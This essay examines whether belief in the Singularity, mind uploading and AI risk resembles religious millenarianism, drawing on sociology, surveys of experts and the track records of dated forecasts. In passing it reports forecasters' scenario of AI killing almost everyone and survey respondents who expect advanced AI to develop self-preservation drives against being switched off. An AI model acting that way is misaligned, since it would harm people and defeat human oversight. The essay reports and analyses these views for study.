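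The best evidence comes from Mormons. In the encyclopedia entry *Transhumanism* (Farman, 2022), the anthropologist Abou Farman surveys ethnographies of transhumanism and singles out Jon Bialecki's study of Mormon transhumanists. Bialecki found that Mormonism and transhumanism "rhyme", and that a group of Mormons had noticed this and were building on it. Hughes reproduces a 2006 document in which the Mormon Transhumanist Association compares the Mormon and transhumanist stories. It says that the Millennium and the Singularity are both near, though critics scoff, and that bodies will change, through resurrection in one story and through genetics and robotics in the other. It also suggests that resurrection may be an ordinance, a religious rite, that people will perform for each other. For these Mormons, the fit between the stories was clearly a reason to accept the transhumanist one.

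Religious transhumanists already believed in life after the turning point and took up technology as a way to reach it. Most transhumanists are not religious, and the millenarian story explains their beliefs less well. The members Hughes surveyed had accepted the story's first and last parts, a flawed human condition and the hope of a better one. If accepting one part of the story led people to the next, they should have found the turning point easy to accept, but most did not. People who expect extinction accept the turning point but leave out the paradise.

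### Books, leaders and meetings

The sociologist Peter Berger argued instead, in *The Sacred Canopy* (1967), that a worldview keeps seeming real to people only while others around them treat it as real. He called this social base a *plausibility structure*. In an earlier book, he and Thomas Luckmann gave the example of the apostle Paul. Saul could become Paul alone, through a vision, but he could remain Paul only among Christians who accepted him as Paul. People with unusual beliefs need such company more than others do, because they meet doubt elsewhere.

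This would be a simple explanation of why these beliefs come in packages. A person joins a group because of one belief, and the friends, books and speakers that keep that belief plausible also make the group's other beliefs seem normal.

Singularitarians had books, leaders and meetings, two of which also appear in Amarasingam's description of new religious movements. Geraci notes that Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky served as directors of transhumanist organizations, and that Singularity University used Kurzweil's books as textbooks. He also quotes the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier's complaint that books on the Singularity were as common in computer science departments "as Rapture images are in an evangelical bookstore".

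Immortalists, people who hope to live for ever, have their own gatherings. Cohen (2021), a doctoral dissertation in religious studies, examines Alcor, a group called People Unlimited, and the yearly Revolution Against Aging and Death Festival in Las Vegas. Cohen tries to understand how immortalists can say they are physically immortal now while still working towards immortality. That claim seems hard to keep up for long without company, so Berger's idea fits this case very well.

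The evidence about AI is thinner. Geraci found that 30 percent of the robotics enthusiasts he surveyed had read an Apocalyptic AI book, and he concludes that Moravec and Kurzweil have "a clear avenue to influence" how these people see robots. But people can read a book without believing it, and the survey cannot show whether readers who accepted uploading also accepted the rest of the package, or whether they already believed it all before reading. At Carnegie Mellon, many of the older robotics staff had read *Mind Children*, but many people there had never discussed such claims. Some of the staff seem to have read the book without talking about it, and Berger considers conversation the most important part.

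A community also cannot explain how the package first came together, because Robert Ettinger combined life extension, machine minds and something like uploading before a movement existed to make the combination respectable. His book on cryonics, *The Prospect of Immortality* (1965), suggests that a person might survive death in some kind of artificial mind. According to Farman, Ettinger was following cybernetics, the postwar study of feedback in machines and living things, which described animals and thermostats in the same terms. He could also draw on science fiction, where minds without bodies were an old idea. The book appeared in 11 languages and got him onto Johnny Carson's television show, but it did not bring him a large following or any volunteers for freezing.

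Berger's theory also doesn't distinguish religion from other beliefs, because he meant it to apply to every view of the world, including secular ones. Chemistry students, for example, learn the periodic table from textbooks, admired teachers and other students who take it for granted. Finding a plausibility structure around belief in the Singularity therefore shows that people hold it in groups, as they do most beliefs.

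### The moderates and the singularitarians

According to a sociological theory of how religious groups split, a sect that becomes respectable tends to play down its more urgent teachings, and members who still want those teachings leave and start a new sect. Bainbridge, who surveyed attitudes to cryonics and mind scanning, had earlier developed a version of this theory with the sociologist Rodney Stark.

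Hughes tells the history of transhumanism in much the same way. The Extropians believed that technology would soon bring a total break with the existing social order. Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce then founded the more academic World Transhumanist Association, which wanted a place in scientific debates. Hughes writes that these moderates "ceded the millennial and apocalyptic message" and that "a millennialist spinoff sect", the singularitarians, soon outflanked them.

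Unlike the story or the plausibility structure, this account explains why different groups hold different packages. The moderates gave up the deadline but still believed in human enhancement. The singularitarians, who kept the deadline, lost much of their faith in enhancement because most of them doubted that people with improved brains could stay in control of machines that are far easier to improve.

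But the dates fit the theory badly. The singularitarians' mailing list opened in 1999, only a year after the association began, and Yudkowsky published his principles in 2000, so they were organizing before the moderates had much time to disappoint anyone. Money may explain their later success better. Hughes reports that Peter Thiel was the main backer of Yudkowsky's institute, and that his donations helped the libertarians and singularitarians dominate the movement after 2009. Hughes also calls the winners a sect, but he is not a neutral judge because he was on the losing side.

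He offers another explanation that doesn't involve religion. Libertarians distrust government, and most singularitarians describe a Singularity that will arrive without any collective effort, so the forecast suits libertarian politics. Two beliefs can attract the same people in this way even if neither supports the other and nobody preaches both.

### TESCREAL and its critics

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru go furthest in arguing that the package is a single thing. They call it TESCREAL, after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want humans to merge with technology and spread through the universe. Rationalists here are members of the community around LessWrong, who try to reason better. Effective altruists use evidence to do as much good as they can, and longtermists think effects on the far future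 are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Gebru and Torres argue in a 2024 paper that these ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of work. Their main historical claim is that the framework behind this race is rooted in the "Anglo-American eugenics tradition", as summarized in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR.

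Torres, who took part in the movement for about a decade before turning against it, argues in the Truthdig article that the ideologies form a single bundle. Torres's reasons are that they grew out of one another from the late 1980s onwards, that the same people shaped several of them, and that their communities have always overlapped. Torres compares them to towns that have spread until nobody can see the borders between them. Torres also says that atheists whose lives lacked "meaning, purpose and hope" invented a secular religion, with a heaven for people to build and AGI as its God, or as a demon if it turns on its makers. On this view, accelerationists such as the investor Marc Andreessen and pessimists such as Yudkowsky disagree only about whether the plan will work.

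The overlap among leaders is well documented, and Torres is right that the movements share a history. But the article defines a "TESCREAList" in two ways, first as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle and later as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". Under the second definition, a woman who reads LessWrong and gives to malaria charities on effective altruists' advice is a TESCREAList even if she has no opinion about AI. An argument that counts people by the looser definition and then attributes to them the beliefs required by the stricter one will overstate how many people hold the whole package.

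The essayist Ozy Brennan raises a similar objection in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Brennan grants that the term helps outsiders see the assumptions Andreessen and Yudkowsky share, which are that human minds are not special, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. But Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions, such as the belief that citizens should elect their leaders, and nobody concludes that they have the same politics. Brennan also says it is not uncommon for effective altruists to worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism.

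Brennan also describes people who accept some of the unusual conclusions but not others. One may work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salary for malaria nets. Another believes in the danger from AI but rejects the view that a larger population of worse-off people can be better than a smaller, happier one. When asked how they chose where to stop, they change the subject. Their selective acceptance is evidence against a single creed, but it is also weak evidence against Brennan's picture of people following arguments. If they cannot say why they accept one conclusion and not the next, something other than argument is influencing them, and their friends' opinions are an obvious candidate.

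Nobody on either side of this dispute provides a count of how many AI researchers hold these beliefs. The 2024 paper, as Jaiswal (2025) summarizes it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, draws on leading figures' writings, investigative journalism and earlier scholarship. Such sources can show where the ideas came from and who promoted them, but not how many researchers believe them. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that the bundle's own critics admit this number is uncertain.

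Later writers have been less careful. In *Red Lines*, Wallens (2026) calls TESCREAL one of the most common belief systems, if not the most common, behind current and former AI company employees' warnings of extinction. She allows that their motives "may vary at an individual level", but gives no evidence of what they believe about uploading, cosmism or anything else in the bundle.

### One premise, several conclusions

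Farman thinks a single idea connects most of these beliefs. In a 2011 conference paper, he grouped transhumanists, AI enthusiasts and singularitarians together as "informatic futurists". Cimino (2011) reports in *‘Informatic futurists’ borrowing and targeting religion, and gaining new credibility* that Farman found they all thought the universe consists of information.

His encyclopedia entry sets out the reasoning. All matter, including the brain, is made of patterns of information, or at least a computer could encode it as such patterns. Humans are then one stage in a development from simple to complex patterns, and superintelligence would be a later one. Since computers can move information from one medium to another, they could in principle move a mind.

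Much of the package follows from this premise, or becomes more likely if it is true. Machines can have minds of their own as well as host human ones, and freezing a corpse makes sense if the frozen brain still contains the pattern. The number of people who could exist depends on the number of computers rather than the amount of farmland, which is how Bostrom can arrive at a figure like 10^58. A person might reach all of these conclusions by reasoning from the premise, without a religious leader or community.

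Farman developed his view in *On Not Dying* (2020), a study of people who pursue immortality through cryonics, the biology of ageing and AI. He insists that secular thought has "its own tradition and logic", and does not think immortalists are secretly religious. In his account, secular people say that everything is matter but have never managed to explain the mind in those terms. Immortalists try to solve this problem by treating the mind as information, which would let a person leave the body without having a soul.

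The anthropologist Jean Langford argues in *Biopolitics In Extremis* that the idea of a person who can exist apart from a body comes from religions whose gods stand outside the world. If she is right, religion could still explain the premise that in turn explains the package. But her case is an analogy between a god separate from the world and a self separate from the body. Ettinger's cybernetic route, which started with machines, is better documented.

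Langford also observes that the book is "less an ethnography of cryonics" than an analysis of secular ideas about death, in which the immortalists mostly represent intellectual positions. Farman therefore shows convincingly that the ideas fit together, but interviews about the order in which particular people came to their beliefs would be better evidence of whether that fit persuaded them.

Russia offers some support, because most of the same package appears there in a different religious and political setting. Bernstein's *Freeze, die, come to life* (2015) describes Russian transhumanists who practise cryonics and plan robot bodies for "consciousness transfer". Farman, summarizing her work, says that they are more interested in family and community than the Americans are. Farman also says that they disagree with one another about how the mind relates to the body, so the premise is disputed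 in Russia too.

The premise does not explain everything, however, and short timelines are the clearest gap. Geraci reports that most contributors to IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special report accepted the premise, agreeing with Moravec and Kurzweil that the brain is a computer and that a machine could in principle equal it, but almost all of them thought this was centuries away. Moravec's shorter timeline also relies on a trend in the cost of computing, and anyone who doubts that trend can accept the premise and still expect a long wait. Longtermism needs a moral premise as well, that people who do not exist yet matter a great deal. Someone who wants a drug against ageing does not need the premise at all and only has to think that doctors can repair the body.

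### An invented example

A hypothetical example shows how strongly a shared premise can link two beliefs. Imagine 1,000 people, half of whom think the mind is computation. In that half, 80 percent expect human-level AI and 60 percent think uploading is possible. In the other half, the figures are 20 percent and 5 percent. Suppose that within each half the two beliefs are independent, so knowing a person's view on one doesn't help predict their view on the other. Then 240 of the 500 people in the first half (80 percent of 60 percent) hold both beliefs.

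| | Mind is computation | Mind is not computation | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI and accept uploading | 240 | 5 | 245 |
| Expect AI only | 160 | 95 | 255 |
| Accept uploading only | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Neither | 40 | 380 | 420 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

In the example, 245 of the 500 people who expect human-level AI accept uploading (49 percent), compared with 80 of the 500 who do not expect it (16 percent). Those who expect AI are about three times as likely to accept uploading because most of them think that the mind is computation. Nobody in the example has influenced anybody else, but a sociologist who surveyed these people without asking about the mind might attribute the pattern to shared religious teaching.

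### What surveys have measured

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, comes closest to measuring a package among AI experts. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, and Field then drew a network in which a line joined two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. (The correlation in the invented example is about 0.35, so a shared premise alone could produce a line like these.)

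People in one cluster saw AI as a tool they could control, and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other cluster saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent, expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation, and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

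The beliefs within each cluster come close to implying one another. If an AI has no goals, it has no reason to resist being switched off, and if people can always switch it off, it is less likely to cause a catastrophe. We should therefore expect these beliefs to correlate. But the survey also found a pattern that fits Berger's account. The least concerned respondents knew least about ideas from AI safety research, such as "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AIs with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. Field thinks better explanations of the concepts would help. Reading the arguments may persuade people, but people who are already worried may read more, and others may learn both the vocabulary and the worry from colleagues. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a single fellowship in Cambridge, where they could have picked up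 both.

Some of the results would also be surprising if respondents shared a single creed. About 57 percent agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that people should care about, while only 27 percent thought that existing methods could produce AGI. So at least 30 percent accepted the first statement but not the second.

The percentages are rough because only one in ten emails got a reply and safety researchers made up less than a tenth of the sample. The survey also provides little evidence about the package of beliefs that scholars of religion describe, because it had no questions about uploading or life extension, and it covered when people should build AGI, not when respondents expected it.

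*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) shows how one belief in the package can be a reason for another. It asked experts to forecast digital minds, meaning computers capable of subjective experience. Their median estimate of the chance that such minds would arrive before AGI was only 27.5 percent, and they said AGI would make digital minds more likely and might help create them. An expert who reasons this way and then comes to expect AGI ten years sooner should expect digital minds sooner too. The two forecasts will move together, as beliefs in the Singularity and in immortality might if people expect superintelligence to cure ageing.

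The same report cites another 2025 survey, in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 percent that AI would have subjective experience by 2034. The 838 members of the American public surveyed gave a median of 30 percent. Very few of them can have belonged to a transhumanist group, so people evidently do not need to belong to one to find at least this part of the package plausible.

### Data that would separate the explanations

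The most useful survey would ask the same people about AI timelines, uploading, life extension, the far future and whether the mind is computation. Researchers could then compare people who hold the same view of the mind. In the invented example, the link between AI and uploading disappears in this comparison, because 60 percent of the half who think the mind is computation accept uploading whether or not they expect AI. If the people in that half who expect AI also held meetings that persuaded another 50 of them that uploading is possible, the figure for them would rise to 290 out of 400, or 72.5 percent, while staying at 60 percent for those who do not expect AI. Such a difference among people who share a view of the mind would suggest social influence or some other link that the survey had missed.

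It would miss some social influence, because a group might teach the premise itself. Someone could join LessWrong for its advice on clear thinking, absorb the view that the mind is computation, and then work out the rest alone. To detect this, researchers would have to question people before they join and again over several years. If newcomers usually accept uploading first and the theory of mind later, the group probably persuaded them. Researchers could also study people who leave. Berger's theory predicts that the whole package of beliefs will weaken once they lose their old company, whereas people who hold it because of the premise should keep it until they change their minds about the premise.

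Experiments could provide further evidence. Field randomly assigned each expert one of four passages to read, including a warning about AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention extinction, and measured their beliefs before and after. A similar experiment could give some people an argument that the mind is computation, without mentioning the future, and give others a story about a corrupt world, a sudden break and a new age, without mentioning minds. If the argument made readers more willing to accept uploading and the story did not, that would favour the shared premise as the explanation.

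Even clear evidence of social influence would not show that religion explains the package, because ordinary politics could have the same effect. Bristow and colleagues worry about "ideological sorting", in which people take sides and adopt their side's whole list of opinions, as many Americans do on guns, taxes and climate change. To show that religion in particular holds the package together, a study would have to find something that sorting does not predict. For example, it might find that people who grew up with the Book of Revelation connect early AI with immortality more often than people who did not, even when they agree about the mind and belong to the same groups.

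## How have the predicted dates held up?

Nobody has run the surveys that would show why people hold these beliefs together, but enough time has passed to check some of the dated forecasts. If singularitarians resemble people waiting for the Rapture, they would expect the Singularity to come just in time to save them, and they would move the date when it fails but keep the belief. The events they promise would also not happen.

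### Just in time to be saved

In 2007 Kevin Kelly proposed the "Maes-Garreau law", named after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. According to *The Maes-Garreau Law*, a page from AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, the law holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall at the latest date the forecaster could live to see. A 40-year-old who expects to live to 80 would put the Singularity about 40 years away, and a 70-year-old with the same expectation would put it about ten years away.

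In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested whether forecasters tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Sotala at Yudkowsky's, where researchers had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI that could match human beings. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. For 55 of them, he and Sotala could also estimate when the forecaster would die. Under the heading "Nerds Don't Get Raptured", they reported that the predicted year fell within five years of the expected death in only 12 cases, or 22 percent. That is about what chance would produce, since a fifth of dates spread evenly over fifty years would fall in any ten-year window.

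AI Impacts also tested the law by checking whether older forecasters expected AI sooner, as they should if people predict dates early enough for AI to save them. In the same collection, the correlation between forecasters' ages and how long they expected to wait was −0.017, practically zero.

Neither test is quite fair to Kelly's law, which covers only favourable predictions. The collection includes both people who hoped to escape death and people who did not, and it counts Kurzweil, Moravec and Good more than once each. Kurzweil's predictions only partly fit the law. He expects a machine to pass for human in conversation in 2029, when he turns 81, which is about how long an American man of his age could expect to live when he published *The Singularity Is Near*. But he expects the Singularity in 2045, when he would be 97, and he takes pills in the hope of living that long.

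Armstrong and Sotala found better evidence for a rival theory, that people always think AI is 15 to 25 years away. Of the 95 predictions, 34 gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts did no better than anyone else, but *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) showed that they had misread a spreadsheet. They thought one column identified experts, but it recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date. They accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the forecasters again. He found that 54 percent of predictions by researchers working on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, as did 47 percent of those by futurists, 27 percent of those by other AI researchers and 13 percent of everyone else's. The groups were small, so these figures are rough.

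A deadline about twenty years away resembles Lindsey's, but it has ordinary explanations. It lets forecasters say their work will matter soon, with little risk that the date will pass during their careers. People also choose careers partly by their forecasts, and someone who thinks AGI is two centuries away has little reason to work on it.

### Festinger's flying saucers

If AI is always twenty years away, the predicted date keeps moving. Cole-Turner thought believers could give up a predicted date and keep their faith. He saw American evangelicals do this when they turned from Lindsey's timetable to Warren's refusal to set dates. In 2012 he left open whether singularitarians would have to do the same.

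The classic study of failed dates is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers joined a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. When no saucers came, she reported a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, the group, which had avoided publicity, then contacted the newspapers and began looking for converts.

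Festinger attributed this to *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with what they see. People who have given up a great deal for a belief may find it easier to persuade others than to admit a mistake.

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), the independent scholar Thomas Kelly used a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers to argue that the original book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. Kelly found that the group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Martin's chief followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, had spread her messages through magazines and flying-saucer clubs. Three days before the predicted flood, Riecken wrote that newspaper coverage had led to "a great deal of proselytizing". After the date passed, the group broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had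 not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She went on teaching for decades under another name, but the 24 volumes her later followers compiled contain no defense of the prediction.

The researchers had also helped cause what they reported. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. When he returned and said his doubts were gone, she brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer, Liz Williams, invented a dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood, and Martin took her arrival as independent confirmation of the prophecy.

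Kelly's evidence discredits the most famous case, but the wider theory may survive. The blog post *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025) quotes a news report saying that not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned it. A reply on LessWrong, *debunking when prophecy fails*, points out that if Kelly is right, Festinger and his colleagues held on to a theory that events had contradicted and campaigned to spread it, which would make them a better example of cognitive dissonance than Martin was. However, ambition would explain their behaviour equally well.

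Other groups provide better evidence. Kelly cites a 1962 study of Pentecostals that found no burst of recruiting after a failed apocalypse, and two studies that found failed dates hurt recruitment among Jehovah's Witnesses. A Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm. But influential reviews by Gordon Melton and Lorne Dawson concluded that religious groups often survive a failed prophecy. Kelly replies that surviving groups are overrepresented because groups that collapse are harder for scholars to find. He adds that both reviews counted Martin's group as a survivor.

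Martin and the Laugheads gave up the flood prediction but kept believing in messages from space, as Cole-Turner would expect. A general belief can outlast a failed date, but, contrary to Festinger's claim, the failure does not reliably make believers more devoted or more eager to recruit.

### Vinge and Kurzweil keep their dates

Neither Vinge nor Kurzweil has had to explain a failed date for the Singularity. The latest date Vinge gave was 2030. He was still arguing for the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum's 2008 report, and he died in 2024.

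Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He calls the prediction "consistent" in a passage that Armstrong and Sotala quote, and in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he kept both the 2029 date and 2045, his date for the Singularity. A fixed date makes a forecast easy to check, but twenty-five years of evidence did not change his 2029 estimate. That is odd for a forecast that he says comes from data, unless progress went exactly as he expected.

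The Turing test forecast has held up well. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute conversations with a person and a language model at the same time. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, prompted to adopt a human persona, as the human 73 percent of the time. This test was easier than the one Kurzweil accepted in a 2002 bet, which requires two-hour interviews.

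Moravec's hardware forecast came true several years early but was little help in predicting when machines would think. By 2002, Japan's Earth Simulator was performing about 35 trillion calculations per second, more than three times his figure for the brain, but nobody regarded it as a mind. Armstrong and Sotala explain the gap by distinguishing insight from "grind", meaning steady work and money, which people can predict fairly well. A forecast that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed is justified only if the forecaster can show that no new insight is necessary, and many such forecasters never tried.

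Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh later examined five well-known predictions, including Kurzweil's from 1999, in a paper that Armstrong summarizes in *[LINK] The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgment.

### The AI Futures Project moves its dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project base their forecasts on explicit models and change their dates often. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might take over AI research during 2027, with one ending in which AI kills almost everyone. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were later.

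The table shows how the median forecasts of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland changed, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The first figure is a rough reconstruction from the 30 percent chance by 2040 that Kokotajlo gave in 2018.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
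| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Both men moved their dates earlier and then later, and they usually gave reasons. In 2022, for example, Lifland moved his median ten years earlier because he had underestimated progress on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In July 2025 he moved it two years later, partly because the group had corrected its model. But he no longer remembers exactly why he made some of the changes. He thinks he moved from 2038 to 2035 partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner, which is the kind of influence Berger described.

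In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the group's scenario against events in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. Even so, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, estimates how long people would need for the coding tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo changed his date partly because he now thought this length was doubling every four months, not every five and a half. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

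A much larger change came less than three months later, on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

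Their main reason was a report that METR had published five days earlier, after an eleven-week investigation of Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year on a combined set of tests since October 2025, up from about 15 before. METR estimated this as a 1.9-fold increase in speed and guessed that by October 2026 AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the extra speed. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which agrees with Lifland and colleagues' estimate that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have had.

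Lifland and colleagues published their reasoning along with the new date. Most of their simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and a version of their full model gave February 2027. They also reported that in August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as it was by November. They listed possible explanations for the mismatch but could not decide which was right, and they warned that they had written the post quickly and might have made errors.

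Outsiders can check only part of this argument. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how difficult the tests are, and the 80 percent figure is an acknowledged guess. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but 凤凰网 reports that the public version leaves out the evidence. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists others who revised their forecasts in response to METR, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Since they were reacting to the same report, their agreement adds little independent support.

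In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), Alex Wennerberg treats the revised forecast as a prophecy and does not try to judge whether it is true. He finds it strange that people who expect a catastrophe write about it so calmly, and he suspects that they take a secret pleasure in the apocalypse and deny it. Some of them may take such pleasure, but his picture of people who have suppressed their fear does not fit Kokotajlo, who, when he shared the new forecast, wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger.

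Kokotajlo's group also behaved differently from Martin, who explained a failure after the date had passed by citing a message that nobody else could check. The AI forecasters revised their date before it arrived, moved it both earlier and later, and said which measurements had persuaded them. They still believe, as they did in April 2025, that people will eventually build superintelligence and might do so soon. This fits Cole-Turner's pattern of a stable faith with adjustable details, but it also fits a seismologist who expects an earthquake on an active fault and keeps revising the odds. Their response if 2028 ends without a superhuman AI researcher will be a better test of the comparison.

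### Clever machines and eternal life

Moravec and Kurzweil's forecasts include both promises of salvation and claims about what machines will be able to do. Critics often rejected the two together, but the promises and the claims have fared very differently.

The sceptics' predictions about machine ability have held up worse than the believers'. Most contributors to IEEE Spectrum's 2008 report thought a machine equal to the brain was centuries away. According to Geraci, Kurzweil replied to such doubters that they imagined progress as linear when it was exponential. Eighteen years after the report, METR was estimating how much AI had sped up AI development. Nobody has yet built the superhuman researcher that Lifland and colleagues predict, so the contributors' forecast has not strictly failed, but it would now come true only if progress almost stopped for a very long time.

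The sceptics' estimate of "centuries" was as definite a forecast as 2029, and it had the same weakness as Moravec's. If human-level AI depended on insights that nobody had yet had, nobody could know when they would come.

More recent sceptics have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd estimates that what they promised in six months generally took six to 18. An 18-month record cannot show who is right about 2045, but it is evidence against the common assumption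 that enthusiasts always exaggerate.

The promises of salvation have had no comparable success. Nobody has uploaded a human mind. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram alone is not a running mind. Some people talk to chatbots that imitate dead relatives, but these are far from the near-perfect replicas that Moravec and Kurzweil expect. Kurzweil's 2005 prediction that intelligence will spread through the "dumb" matter beyond Earth also remains unfulfilled.

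In a 2018 essay for CenSAMM, a British centre for the study of apocalyptic movements, Geraci wrote that Moravec's vision "appears little closer than it did in the 1980s". Kurzweil was then leading a team at Google that worked on suggested replies to emails, and Geraci doubted that such work would lead to godlike machines. He was right about immortality, which still looks remote, but his remark also covered machine intelligence, and on that it has held up badly. He did allow that extrapolating from measured progress was more promising than trusting a vision seen at night.

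Kurzweil can reply that 2045 is still nineteen years away, and that he expects superhuman machines to solve the problems. This is reasonable for ageing, which may yield to better science. Uploading is harder to settle, because people dispute whether a copy would be the same person. Resurrecting the dead requires enough information about them, and no amount of intelligence can recover that information if the traces are gone. Nobody will be able to check by 2045 whether the universe is waking up, because light takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star beyond the Sun.

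Kurzweil's forecasts therefore most resemble religion where they have produced no results, and least where people can measure them. In 2008, a comparison with the Rapture would have given someone good reason to doubt his predictions of eternal life and a waking universe, but it would have been a serious mistake to dismiss his predictions about machines on the same grounds.

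## Does likeness to religion count against AI risk arguments?

People can check Kurzweil's predictions about machines by waiting until 2029 or 2045, but those who warn that AI could kill everyone cannot recommend waiting to find out. Critics therefore often judge their warning by its resemblance to religion.

Scholars who study the resemblance to religion have mostly avoided counting it against AI risk arguments. Geraci wrote in 2010 that the religious content of popular books on robots deserves public debate "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions". He was partly concerned with public funding. If a government funds robotics partly because officials have been influenced by a promise of immortality, citizens should know that, even if the promise turns out to be sound.

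In 2018 Geraci went further, arguing in *Engineering Prophecies* that the parallels with religious prophecy "call into question the likelihood" of transcendent machines and immortal robot bodies, because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. He was doubting promises of salvation, not warnings of extinction. He also objected that exponential growth cannot continue for ever and that surprises cannot be predicted from a trend line, but neither objection depends on the likeness to religion.

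Thelot also argues that the similarity of AI warnings to older prophecies makes them "of less concern in the making of policy" and more interesting as a sign of ancient anxieties. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, by an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies, is more cautious. The student is 95 percent sure that the parallels exist and should lower the credibility of predictions of an AI apocalypse to some degree, but does not know by how much. The student also accepts that AI is a real risk.

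### From "religious" to "unjustified"

The reasoning behind this step might go as follows:

1. People believe that AI could destroy humanity because they have inherited a story about the end of the world.
2. That story would make them expect the end whether or not AI was dangerous.
3. Their belief is therefore unjustified.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Guy Kahane described its general form in a 2011 paper on evolution and ethics. If the process that explains why a person holds a belief is "off track", because it does not respond to whether the belief is true, then the belief lacks justification. This does not show that the belief is false. Someone who predicts the winner of a horse race from a dream has no justification for the prediction, but it may still be correct.

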